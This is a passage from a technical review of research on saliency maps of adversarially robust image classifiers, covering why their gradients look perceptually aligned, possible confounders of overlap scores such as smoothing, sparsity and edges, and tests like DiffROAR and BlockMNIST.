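*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, by Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, makes the idea exact. It splits the gradient $g$ of a model's output $f$ into a part along the surface and a part $g_{\text{off}}$ perpendicular to it. A small random change $u$, with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, alters the output by about $\langle g, u\rangle$, and the average square of this is $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$. If only the perpendicular part $u_{\text{off}}$ of the noise is added, the average square is $\sigma^2\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$. As the noise shrinks,

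$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\right]} \;\to\; \frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

If a model's output barely changes when an image moves off the surface, its gradient must lie almost along the surface. The theorem shows that these two properties are equivalent, but it does not explain why adversarial training, which guards against changes in every direction, should produce either.

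Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju's explanation is that the two kinds of robustness affect accuracy differently. A classifier has to respond to some changes along the surface, such as those that turn a cat into a dog, so suppressing these responses makes it less accurate. Suppressing responses to changes that leave the surface doesn't reduce accuracy, so training should do this first. They support this argument with experiments but have no rigorous proof that training works this way.

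The study estimated a 128-dimensional surface around each CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 pixel values. A gradient in a random direction would have only about 4% of its squared length along such a surface. As l2 adversarial training grew stronger, a ResNet-18 became steadily less sensitive to changes that leave the surface, while its sensitivity along the surface stayed roughly constant. Still stronger training also reduced sensitivity along the surface, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. This explains why gradients in the study looked most natural at an intermediate level of robustness.

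Penalising large gradients and using randomized smoothing produced the same pattern. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had already reported that, judged by eye, networks trained with a gradient penalty had clearer gradients than adversarially trained ones. In the other direction, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) report in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* that training networks to have interpretable gradients makes them more robust.

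A gradient that lies along the surface can still miss the object. A photograph of a dog on snow is as natural as one of the same dog on grass, so a change confined to the background can stay on the surface. To predict where the gradient falls, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju consider an ideal classifier that knows exactly how likely each picture is within each class. Its gradient for class $y$ is

$$\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid y) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\,\nabla \log p(x \mid j)$$

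If the background is independent of both the label and the object, it contributes the same amount to $\nabla \log p(x \mid j)$ for every class $j$. The probabilities $p(j \mid x)$ add up to 1, so these contributions cancel and the classifier's gradient is zero on the background.

This prediction about overlap held in an experiment designed to meet its condition. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju placed the letter "A" above or below each handwritten digit, so that the letter carried no information about the label. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger in a network trained with l2 PGD.

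The condition often fails in photographs. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju note that in a large dataset of diverse classes, the background may be correlated with the class, so no part of the picture is irrelevant. ImageNet, the source of most of the evidence on overlap with boxes, is such a dataset. If a beach makes some ImageNet labels more likely than others, even the ideal classifier's gradient will include the beach.

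### Features that small perturbations cannot reverse

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute the difference to the features each model uses. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, some features help a standard model predict the label, but an imperceptible change to the picture can alter what they indicate. A robust model cannot rely on such features, so it has to use ones that people can see. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' toy problem are an example, because an attack can turn them towards the wrong label.

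On this account, a standard model's noisy gradient may be accurate, and it looks meaningless because the model uses patterns that people cannot see. Wang and colleagues instead attribute at least part of the noise to gradients that misrepresent the nearby decision boundary.

The choice of norm affects which patterns a robust model can use. Suppose a pattern raises some pixel values and lowers others, all by the same amount, and a model detects it by averaging over the $n$ values it covers. An l-infinity attack with a bound of 4/255 can reverse any pattern fainter than four brightness steps, however large the pattern is. An l2 attack with a bound of $\epsilon$ can shift each of the $n$ values by only $\epsilon/\sqrt{n}$. With a bound of 3.0, the shift is about 20 steps for a pattern covering 500 pixels but only 2 steps for one covering a whole picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Training with this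 l2 bound should therefore discourage a model from using small, faint details more than from using a faint tint across a whole scene.

Green grass behind a cow differs from sand by far more than any of these amounts. The account therefore predicts that robust models use visible patterns, but not that those patterns belong to the object. If robust models also depend more on outlines, there is some indirect reason to expect more overlap with the object. *Interpretable Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, describes work in which robust models relied less on texture and more on shape. Those shapes could still belong to things in the background, such as fences and trees.

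The account's formal support is also limited. Ilyas and colleagues show that a robust model's gradient aligns more closely with the line between the centres of two classes, but only for linear models, according to Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues, who doubt that a single direction could work for an entire class in a deep network.

### Adding the same function to every class score

All of these accounts assume that a model's gradient is informative about how it classifies. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that this can fail for the gradient of a class score, which is what an ordinary saliency map displays. A network turns its scores $f_i$ into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials of all scores. Adding any function $g(x)$ of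 the picture to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same number:

$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The probabilities and predictions stay the same, but the gradient of each score changes from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i + \nabla g$, where $g$ can be any differentiable function.

Suppose a two-class classifier is given a picture with one object pixel $o$ and one background pixel $b$. If the class scores are $3b$ and $-3b$, the prediction depends only on the background, and the saliency map for the first class puts all of its attribution there. Adding $10o$ to both scores puts 77% of the attribution on the object, but the difference between the scores is still $6b$, so the prediction still depends only on the background.

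Adding the same function of the picture to every class score can change the score gradients without changing the label. Nobody does this on purpose, so Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the score gradients of real networks have any recognisable structure. They point out that the exponential of a class score can be read as a measure of how common a picture is within that class. The score gradient is then the direction in which the picture becomes more typical of the class, according to a model of images implicit in the classifier. Adding a function to every score changes this model's estimate of how common the picture is overall.

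They tested this with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. They trained one network to make its hidden model match the real distribution of pictures, one to make the match worse, and one with a penalty on large gradients. To judge the hidden models, they generated pictures by following each network's score gradients and had a separate classifier label them.

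| Training | Accuracy on test pictures | Generated pictures labelled as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Better match | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Worse match | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The networks trained for a better match or with a gradient penalty had the clearest gradients, and the network with the worse match had the noisiest. But the network with the worse match was more accurate than the one with the better match, so the clarity of a network's gradients did not reliably indicate how well it classified.

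In another test, Srinivas and Fleuret removed the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least important, then measured the standard network's accuracy. The standard network stayed more accurate when the pixels were chosen using gradients from the better-matched and penalised networks than when they were chosen using its own. A clear gradient may therefore contain useful information about the pictures that is not specific to the network it came from.

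Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that training the hidden model to match real pictures may have similar effects to adversarial training, but they did not test this. The conjecture fits the later finding in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that moderately strong l2 adversarial training brings gradients closer to an estimate of the typical direction.

Adding the same function to every class score does not change the gradient of the loss, so it cannot explain the pictures that Tsipras and colleagues published in 2018. But it could affect the box scores of Wang and colleagues, who take gradients of the class score before the softmax. Subtracting the average class score from each score before taking the gradient would remove any shared function. In the two-pixel example, this returns all of the attribution to the background. If robust models' maps still overlapped objects more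 than standard models' maps after this subtraction, a shared function could not fully explain their advantage.

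## Other causes of a higher overlap score

Adding the same function of the image to every class score can raise overlap without changing any prediction. Overlap can also rise for more ordinary reasons, even if the model relies no more on the object. A robust model's map may be smoother than a standard model's, concentrate on fewer pixels, or trace outlines that are in the picture regardless of what the model has learned. The choice of pictures, networks and thresholds may also favour one model. These causes affect the scores differently, so suitable controls can test for them.

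### Smoother maps

Scores that select pixels reward a map for covering the object, and a blurred map covers more of it. Take a grid of 9 by 9 pixels with a 5 by 5 object in the middle. A map highlights nine of the object's pixels, in every second row and column, so that no two touch. All nine lie on the object but they cover little of it:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 9}{9 + 25} = 0.53$$

Now replace every value with the average of the 3 by 3 block around it. The highlighted area becomes a solid square of 49 pixels, which contains the whole object and a border one pixel wide:

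$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 25}{49 + 25} = 0.68$$

The model is the same in both cases. Other scores for the same two maps change by different amounts, and some fall:

| Score | Nine isolated pixels | After a 3 by 3 blur |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Recall | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| IoU of all highlighted pixels | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| IoU of the box around the largest patch | 0.04 | 0.51 |
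| Mass | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Blurring the map raises the IoU of the box around its largest connected patch more than tenfold, enough to pass the usual test of an IoU of at least 0.5. The map fails this test before the blur because that patch is a single pixel. The mass score falls because the blur moves 40% of the attribution off the object.

Real gradients have positive and negative values scattered over the whole picture, so smoothing them can raise the mass score too. Suppose neighbouring background pixels have values of +1 and −1, while neighbouring pixels on an equally large object are both +1. The mass score ignores negative values, so it is 0.67. If the evaluator averages each pair of neighbours first, the background cancels out and the score rises to 1. If the evaluator takes absolute values before averaging, nothing cancels and the score is 0.50. A fair comparison therefore needs the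 same blur for both models, applied at the same stage.

SmoothGrad is a second control, and it averages over nearby pictures instead of neighbouring pixels. With $S_c$ as the class score and $e_i$ as random noise, the map is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x S_c(x + e_i)$$

SmoothGrad averages the gradients computed on noisy copies of a picture. Noack and colleagues followed the method's original recommendation of 50 noisy copies, with noise of standard deviation 0.15 on pixel values from 0 to 1. As the number of copies grows, the average approaches the gradient of the class score averaged over noisy pictures. SmoothGrad can therefore produce a cleaner map that describes a smoothed version of the network, not the network that assigned the label.

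Wang and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained against l2 perturbations. When they applied SmoothGrad to both models, the robust model's advantage in mass score shrank by about half.

The results for other kinds of map are also consistent with smoothing as a partial explanation. Grad-CAM and RISE produce smooth maps for any network, and Nourelahi and colleagues found no significant advantage for robust networks with either method on pictures that both networks labelled correctly. If robust gradients score higher mainly because they are smoother, the advantage should disappear when both maps are already smooth. But the same pattern would appear if adversarial training changed the gradients near the pixels and left the late layers mostly unchanged.

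Blurring the plain gradients of both models with a range of blur widths would help decide between these possibilities. The evaluator would choose the best width for each model on one set of pictures and compare the models on another. If the standard model caught up at its best width, smoothing would be enough to explain the difference. If the robust model stayed ahead at every width, smoothing could not be the whole explanation.

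### Sparser maps

Adversarial training can also concentrate attribution on fewer pixels, and there is a mathematical reason to expect this after l-infinity training in particular. The worst small l-infinity attack raises the loss by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values in the loss gradient $g$. To a first approximation, then, l-infinity training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x, y) + \epsilon\,\|g\|_1\right]$$

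where $\|g\|_1$ is that sum. Gong and colleagues derive this from a general rule that pairs each limit on the perturbation with a penalty on the gradient. For an l2 bound, the penalty is $\epsilon$ times the gradient's Euclidean length.

The penalty that l-infinity training puts on a linear classifier's weights favours sparser maps than the penalty from l2 training. Suppose the classifier can recognise an object from two pixels, with values of 1 and 0.8, and must give it a score of 1. L-infinity training penalises the absolute sum of the weights, which is smallest when they are (1, 0), so only the first pixel is used. Both pixels are used under l2 training, because it penalises the Euclidean length of the weights, which is smallest at about (0.61, 0.49). Sparsity is therefore a more plausible alternative explanation for results from l-infinity training than for Wang and colleagues' scores,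 which come from an l2-trained network.

Chalasani and colleagues reported in 2020 that l-infinity training tends to give sparse and stable integrated-gradients maps. They regarded the sparseness as an advantage because a sparse map includes only the inputs that contribute significantly. Later work treated it as a weakness. *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2023) builds on a finding by Duan and colleagues that l-infinity training makes attribution very unequal and leaves the model vulnerable when a few important pixels change.

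They measure inequality with the Gini index, which economists use for incomes. With the $n$ attribution values $\phi_i$ sorted from smallest to largest,

$$\mathrm{Gini} = \frac{2\sum_i i\,\phi_i}{n\sum_i \phi_i} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

A map with the same value everywhere has an index of 0. If a share $p$ of the pixels have equal attribution and the rest have none, the index is $1-p$. Chen and colleagues calculated the index for single pixels and for blocks of pixels in the saliency maps of ResNet-18 networks.

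| Pictures and training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Gini, pixels | Gini, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, standard | 77.56% | 0.00% | 0.530 | 0.342 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 57.62% | 24.61% | 0.666 | 0.527 |
| ImageNet-100, standard | 87.32% | 0% | 0.544 | 0.328 |
| ImageNet-100, l-infinity | 70.74% | 33.28% | 0.933 | 0.565 |
| ImageNet-100, l-infinity with distillation | 72.18% | 31.20% | 0.694 | 0.532 |

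On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the robust network's map was as unequal as one in which 7% of the pixels share all the attribution equally, compared with 46% for the standard network. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-100, which has small images.

The last row comes from a method that partly separates sparsity from robustness. During l-infinity training, Chen and colleagues rewarded the network for having a gradient similar in direction to that of a fixed standard network. This removed about 61% of the rise in the pixel-level index, while the network kept 94% of its accuracy under attack. The block-level index hardly changed, so the important pixels still clustered in a few regions, but the attribution was spread more evenly within them. In the examples they show, these regions mostly lie on recognisable parts such as a bird's wings, and the background has fewer strong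 pixels than in the standard network's maps.

The paper does not compare these maps with bounding boxes. Such a comparison could rule out extreme sparsity as the reason for the ordinary robust network's score, if the distilled network's maps overlapped objects just as much.

Sparser attribution maps tend to have lower recall because fewer pixels stand out, but they can have a higher mass score because their strong values are larger relative to their weak ones. Squaring a Grad-CAM map raises its ratio of object to background attribution for the same reason.

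To control for contrast, the evaluator can give both maps the same set of values. The robust map's highest value goes to the standard map's highest-ranked pixel, its second-highest value to the second-ranked pixel, and so on. The two maps then have the same Gini index and differ only in where the high values lie. This doesn't change the rank score, the pointing game or box localization at the best threshold, because they depend only on the order of the pixels. Larger contrasts without a change in pixel order therefore cannot explain the gains that Nourelahi and colleagues found for robust gradients on the pointing game and box localization. Such contrasts could partly explain the mass scores of Wang and colleagues and the ratios of Santos and colleagues.

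Sparse maps may also reflect a model that relies on fewer pixels. On ImageNet-100, adding noise to the pixels with the highest attribution gave the l-infinity network an error rate of around 70%, compared with around 10% for the distilled network. But the l-infinity network was also more vulnerable than the standard one to noise on randomly chosen pixels, so the highlighted pixels alone may not explain its high error rate.

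Some robust models have maps that are not sparse. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (Bok, Waseda and colleagues, 2026) examined CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and four versions of it made robust with l-infinity bounds of 2/255 or 4/255. The researchers trained linear decoders to predict each network's internal representation of a picture from brain scans of a person looking at it. They then hid patches of the picture and measured how much less closely the prediction matched the network's representation.

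All the maps were very diffuse. For the first participant, the average Gini index was 0.233 for standard CLIP and 0.236 to 0.265 for the robust versions. A normalised measure of spread, which is 1 for a perfectly even map, was 0.991 for standard CLIP and 0.987 to 0.989 for the robust versions. A 224 by 224 map spread evenly over only half its pixels would score 0.94 on this measure.

The maps differed more when Bok and colleagues reduced them to coarser grids by keeping the highest value in each block. The robust versions' attribution became more concentrated, while standard CLIP's stayed about as spread out. The highest 1% of pixels in the standard and robust maps also barely overlapped, with an average IoU below 0.1. However, Bok and colleagues found no clear statistical evidence that standard CLIP gave more weight to the background.

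These maps depend on a brain decoder as well as on the network, and the method itself makes them smooth because it adds up the effects of patches up to 65 pixels wide. They therefore do not contradict the finding that l-infinity training makes pixel gradients sparse, but they suggest that the sparsity may not carry over to maps made by hiding parts of the picture.

### Maps that trace outlines

A map that follows outlines gets a high score whenever the object has the strongest outlines in the picture. In the 9 by 9 grid, the 16 pixels along the object's border have an F1 score of 0.78, higher than the blurred map's, and the box around them fits the object exactly. An edge detector, a program that marks abrupt changes in brightness, could produce this map without any classifier. If the background contained another 16 edge pixels, F1 would fall to 0.56. Tracing outlines should therefore score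 much higher on plain backgrounds than on cluttered ones.

Some attribution methods, such as gradient times input and integrated gradients, multiply the gradient by the image, which puts the image's outlines directly into the attribution map. This multiplication cannot explain most of the improvement that Wang and colleagues found, because the mass score also rose by 0.13 for the plain gradient, which does not use it. The score rose by 0.17 for gradient times input and 0.15 for integrated gradients.

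A plain gradient can still follow outlines if the network responds strongly to edges. Since l-infinity and l2 training both discourage reliance on faint patterns, robust networks may respond more to high-contrast areas, whether or not these help to identify the class. In Gong and colleagues' artificial images, maps from adversarially trained networks were strongest on the distinguishing features, especially along their boundaries. Those edges belonged to the right region, but in a photograph the edges might belong to something other than the object, such as a fence.

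*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two checks to detect maps that look sensible regardless of what the model has learned. One replaces the trained network's weights with random values, and the other trains the network on randomly shuffled labels. If the map hardly changes, it cannot contain much information about what the network learned. According to Gong and colleagues, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients proved insufficiently sensitive in these checks to the model or to the process that generated the data. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites existing work implying that, among gradient-based methods, only the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass such checks.

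Those verdicts are about attribution methods, and a method that passes on a standard network may not pass on a robust one. The overlap scores for robust models all come from trained networks, so they don't show whether it would. Randomizing the weights would also be a rather easy test for a robust model to pass, because it would erase everything the model had learned, including its robustness. The model's map would probably change completely even if adversarial training had mainly taught it to respond to edges.

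A harder test would be to train two networks adversarially, one on the correct labels and one on shuffled labels, and compare how far their gradients overlap the objects. If the second network scored nearly as well, most of the overlap would come from adversarial training and not from knowledge of the classes. The experiment may only work with a small set of pictures or a small $\epsilon$, because the second network would have to memorise arbitrary labels and also withstand attacks.

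A simpler check uses pictures that contain two objects of different classes. A model's map for "dog" should fall mainly on the dog and its map for "bicycle" mainly on the bicycle, while a map that only traces outlines would look much the same for both. Studies could also score the output of an edge detector on the same pictures. Beating this baseline would be better evidence for robust models than beating a noisy standard gradient.

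### Pictures, networks and thresholds

Differences in accuracy complicate every comparison between robust and standard models. Scoring only pictures that both models label correctly keeps the robust model's extra mistakes out of the comparison, but it leaves a highly selected set of pictures. Nourelahi and colleagues tested a standard ResNet-50 that labels 76% of ImageNet pictures correctly and a robust one that labels 56% correctly. For that pair, this method excludes between 44% and 68% of the pictures.

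If only pictures that both models classify correctly are compared, the result applies only to pictures that the robust model, the weaker classifier, can recognise. These may have larger objects, plainer backgrounds or more typical views. The selection also excludes at least 26% of the pictures that the standard model gets right, but possibly none of those that the robust model gets right. Comparing pictures with similar object sizes and similar confidence from the two models would control for more of the differences between the models.

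Lower accuracy might also affect the gradients, although the results for one-step AdvProp and for people's clicks suggest that it does not fully explain the higher overlap scores. To measure its effect, a researcher could stop training a standard network at 56% accuracy and score its maps.

A model whose maps tend towards the middle of the picture can score higher when the objects are also in the middle. In the grid example, a fixed 5 by 5 square in the centre gets a perfect F1 score. If the object moves two pixels up and two to the left, into a corner, the same square scores 0.36. To test for this, researchers can crop photographs so that the object is off-centre and see which model's score falls more, or compare each model with a centre baseline on the same pictures.

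Most studies score only one trained network of each kind, although training the same network again can produce different maps. Gong and colleagues trained pairs of networks with different random starting weights, and exchanged 10% of the training pictures for test pictures. The saliency maps within a pair were much more alike after adversarial training than after standard training. A single standard network therefore represents its kind less reliably than a single robust one, and comparing one of each could exaggerate or hide a typical difference.

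Localization accuracy can vary widely between training runs. KC and Zhang (2021), in *Improving the trustworthiness of image classification models by utilizing bounding-box annotations*, trained ResNet-50 networks three times on photographs of birds. With a penalty on large gradients but no adversarial training, localization accuracy averaged 0.30, with a spread of ±0.169. Standard training averaged 0.236, a difference much smaller than that spread. Someone who trained only one network with the penalty could have concluded that it greatly improved the maps or that it made them worse. Measuring the typical effect of adversarial training would therefore require several networks trained with it and several trained without it.

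The overlap score also depends on the threshold. The blurred map in the 9 by 9 grid contains three different positive values. Selecting only the cells with the highest value gives an F1 score of 0.28, including the middle value raises it to 0.65, and including all three gives 0.68. A single fixed threshold can therefore lower a model's score because of how its values are distributed. Setting a separate threshold for each model gives the evaluator more freedom, but if the evaluator chooses it on the same pictures used for the final score, it will partly fit chance features of those pictures, which may raise one model's score more than the other's.

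Nourelahi and colleagues avoided this by tuning the threshold on separate images. Reporting the score at every threshold would be more informative, and the rank score doesn't require a threshold.

### Training that changes the maps directly

These controls alter the maps or the choice of pictures. Researchers have also altered the training, to find out whether clearer maps and robustness can occur separately. KC and Zhang did this with bounding boxes. They added the squares of the loss gradient to the loss, with one weight inside the box $B$ and another outside it:

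$$L + \lambda_1 \sum_{j \in B}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}\right)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_{j \notin B}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}\right)^2$$

They compared this with standard training, with an equal penalty everywhere, and with training on pictures whose background they had blacked out.

| Training | Localization accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.236 ± 0.020 |
| Background blacked out | 0.30 ± 0.021 |
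| Equal penalty everywhere | 0.30 ± 0.169 |
| Separate penalties inside and outside the box | 0.343 ± 0.012 |

Overlap can thus rise by nearly half without adversarial examples. But the score also requires a correct label, so part of the gain may come from better classification. In the example KC and Zhang show, the network trained on blacked-out backgrounds produces a dispersed map that does not focus on the bird, even though this kind of training scored higher than standard training.

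The network with separate penalties was also more resistant to attacks, but the test used only FGSM, a weak one-step attack. KC and Zhang selected different penalty weights for each attack size, so their curve of robust accuracy does not describe any single network. They could also choose from 196 combinations of weights for the separate penalties but only 14 for the equal penalty, which gave the separate penalties an advantage.

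A network can depend on the background even when its gradient there is low. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that levels off, where the slope is zero although the output depends on the input. Similarly, a gradient penalty could make the network insensitive to small changes in the grass around a bird, while replacing the grass with water would still change the label. Adversarial training might have the same effect, since it also makes the network less sensitive to small changes.

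Noack and colleagues reversed the question and asked whether a network becomes robust if its training gives it interpretable gradients. They first trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 with an l2 bound of 80/255 and computed its SmoothGrad maps. They then trained a second network on unaltered pictures, rewarding it when its gradient $J_c$ for the correct class pointed in the same direction as the first network's map $I$:

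$$L_{\text{class}} - \lambda_d \cos(J_c, I) + \lambda_m \|J_c\|$$

The last term keeps the gradient small, which can by itself make a network more robust. To separate this effect from the map's effect, Noack and colleagues also trained one network on maps with randomly shuffled pixels and another with only a penalty on the gradients of all classes.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered | l2 attack, 80/255 | l-infinity attack, 8/255 |
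|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.00% | 11.84% | 0.01% |
| Gradient penalty only | 85.41% | 58.96% | 2.51% |
| Shuffled maps of the robust network | 85.70% | 58.20% | 1.87% |
| Maps of a standard network | 84.39% | 53.84% | 1.84% |
| Maps of the robust network | 85.69% | 63.71% | 14.25% |
| Adversarial training, l2, 80/255 | 90.34% | 75.14% | 25.37% |

Small gradients account for most of the improvement against the l2 attack, because even the shuffled maps raised accuracy from 12% to 58%. The content of the maps mattered much more against the stronger l-infinity attack. The network trained on the robust network's maps reached more than half of that network's accuracy, although its training included no attacked pictures.

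The pattern of the gradients, and not only their size, is therefore connected with robustness. But the maps came from a robust network and may have passed on information about which features it uses, whether or not people find those features meaningful. Noack and colleagues argue that this does not fully explain the result, since SmoothGrad maps worked better against l-infinity attacks than the same network's plain gradients (14.25% compared with 8.2%). They did not measure overlap with the object, so the experiment links robustness to gradients that resemble a robust network's, but does not show whether those gradients fall on the object.

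Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian (2020), in *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks on image changes based on the object's position instead of computed attacks. They lowered the pixel values inside the object's bounding box by up to 8/255 and raised those outside by the same amount. Early in training they mostly used random changes, then gradually introduced the box-based ones. If robustness followed from knowing where the object is, this training should make a network much more robust.

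Training with boxes made the network hardly more robust than training with random noise on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small pictures. Under a PGD attack with an l-infinity bound of 1/255, the network trained with boxes classified 9.79% of pictures correctly, compared with 1.04% for a standard network. A network trained with random noise of the same maximum size reached 9.45%, so nearly all of the improvement came from noise. PGD training reached 18.91%. On a collection of flower photographs with outlined flowers, the method's lead over random noise was slightly larger, at 66.17% against 64.56%, while PGD training reached 72.38%.

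Knowledge of the object's position, at least in this form, thus adds little to robustness. Robustness could still improve overlap. Mangla and colleagues do not report an overlap score for the trained networks' own maps, so it is unclear whether training with boxes made the networks' gradients fall on the object.

Gong and colleagues varied the shape of the maps within adversarial training. They trained EfficientNets on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with several kinds of perturbation. The l-infinity version penalises the sum of absolute gradient values. The elastic-net version adds a penalty on their squares, and the group version favours gradients confined to a few whole patches. They measured the usefulness of each map with DiffROAR, where higher scores are better. It compares how well the label can be predicted after removing the highest-ranked pixels with how well it can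 be predicted after removing the lowest-ranked ones.

| Training | Accuracy | Gini | DiffROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.04% | 46.53% | 1.81% |
| l-infinity, 0.01 | 90.46% | 56.73% | 2.95% |
| l-infinity, 0.05 | 84.13% | 62.04% | 2.12% |
| l-infinity, 0.10 | 78.85% | 65.53% | 1.97% |
| Elastic net, 0.01 and 0.05 | 87.67% | 57.35% | 3.24% |
| Group, 1.00 | 83.80% | 52.70% | 0.40% |

The maps became steadily sparser as the l-infinity bound grew, but they were most useful at the smallest bound, and their usefulness then fell almost to the level of standard training. The strongest group version had sparser maps than the standard network but a much lower DiffROAR score. A sparser map therefore does not necessarily identify the informative pixels better.

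Gong and colleagues also added the gradient penalties directly to standard training. According to the first-order argument, this should have nearly the same effect as adversarial training, but the resulting maps had no clear structure. They attribute this to such penalties being hard to optimise. Adversarial training might also affect the maps in ways that the first-order argument leaves out.

The 2026 framework for explanation-guided adversarial training starts from the premise that robustness alone does not make a model use meaningful features. A network's map can stay the same under attack and still highlight the background. The framework therefore combines four terms:

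$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{guide}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{reg}}$$

The training objective in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training* includes an adversarial term that keeps both the prediction and the Grad-CAM map stable under a PGD attack. A guidance term penalises differences between the Grad-CAM map and a reference mask of the relevant region, and another term controls how the network behaves on mixtures of training images. The paper reports that removing any one of these terms reduces either robustness or map quality, which suggests that adversarial training does not provide all the benefits of the guidance term.

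Guidance rewards a network during training when its attribution map agrees with the object mask, so a high overlap score for a guided network would be weak evidence about the effect of robustness. A useful experiment would compare four networks of the same design: a standard one, one with adversarial training only, one with guidance only, and one with both. The difference in overlap score between the first two would measure the effect of robustness without guidance.

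The same design would help separate the effects of robustness and smoothness. The user study in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* smoothed internal feature maps only in combination with adversarial training. Adding a network with smoothing but no adversarial training, and scoring all four networks against boxes, would show how much this smoothing alone raises the overlap score.

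## Tests of whether the maps show what the model uses

Overlap scores can't establish whether a map shows what the model uses, so researchers test this separately, usually by changing the pixels that the map ranks highly. In the most thorough of these tests, the gradients of robust models identify informative pixels much better than those of standard models. The insertion and deletion tests are more common, but they can't compare the two kinds of model fairly, and one favours robust models while the other favours standard models.

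### DiffROAR

Anyone who reads a saliency map assumes that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this assumption with a measure called DiffROAR, which takes four steps:

1. Train a network, standard or robust, and rank the pixels of every picture by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's score.
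2. Make two copies of the training and test pictures. In one copy, keep only the top $k$ per cent of each picture's pixels and set the rest to zero. In the other, keep only the bottom $k$ per cent.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy.
4. Subtract the second network's test accuracy from the first's:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = A_{\text{top}}(k) - A_{\text{bottom}}(k)$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. A positive score means pixels with large gradients carry more information about the label than pixels with small gradients, and a negative score means the opposite. An older test, ROAR (remove and retrain), measures only the effect of the top-ranked pixels. Shah and colleagues added the bottom-ranked pixels because the assumption is about the difference between the two groups.

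Each score was an average over five runs. The tests used four image datasets and both l2 and l-infinity PGD training. ImageNet-10 groups 80,000 ImageNet images into ten broad classes.

| Pictures | Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | Two hidden layers | Positive | Positive, about 10 to 30 points higher at $k$ = 10% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Two hidden layers | No better than random for most $k$ | Positive |
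| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for $k$ below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | Negative for $k$ below 40% | Positive |

The negative scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 mean that a new network learned more from the pixels that the standard network's gradient ranked lowest than from those it ranked highest. Adversarial training raised scores across several architectures. At $k$ = 20%, standard versions of DenseNet-121, Inception-v3 and VGG-11 scored about −5, 2 and 1 points, while versions trained with an l-infinity bound of 6/255 scored about 15.

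The pattern also held when Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the gradient of the loss, so a function shared by all the class scores can't be why robust gradients look better in this test.

Larger values of $\epsilon$ raised the score on all four collections, with either norm. But in Gong and colleagues' test on Imagenette, the score fell as the l-infinity bound grew from 0.01 to 0.10. The larger bound is about 26/255, far above the 6/255 used for the three extra architectures, so the benefit may grow only up to some moderate bound. Gong and colleagues' scores were also much smaller, which suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the data and how the test is run.

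Earlier work with ROAR supports the same conclusion. Kim and colleagues used both ROAR and its counterpart KAR, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and retrains. Scores rose with the strength of the attack used in training, except for the plain gradients of l2-trained networks under KAR. *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that models more vulnerable to attack had lower ROAR scores. However, its best model is a hybrid that learns to generate images as well as classify them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

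### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

DiffROAR assumes that the new networks learn to use the same features as the original one, which is hard to check on photographs. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a set of images whose relevant pixels are known in advance. Each image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other contains a square with lines across it, which carries no information about the label.

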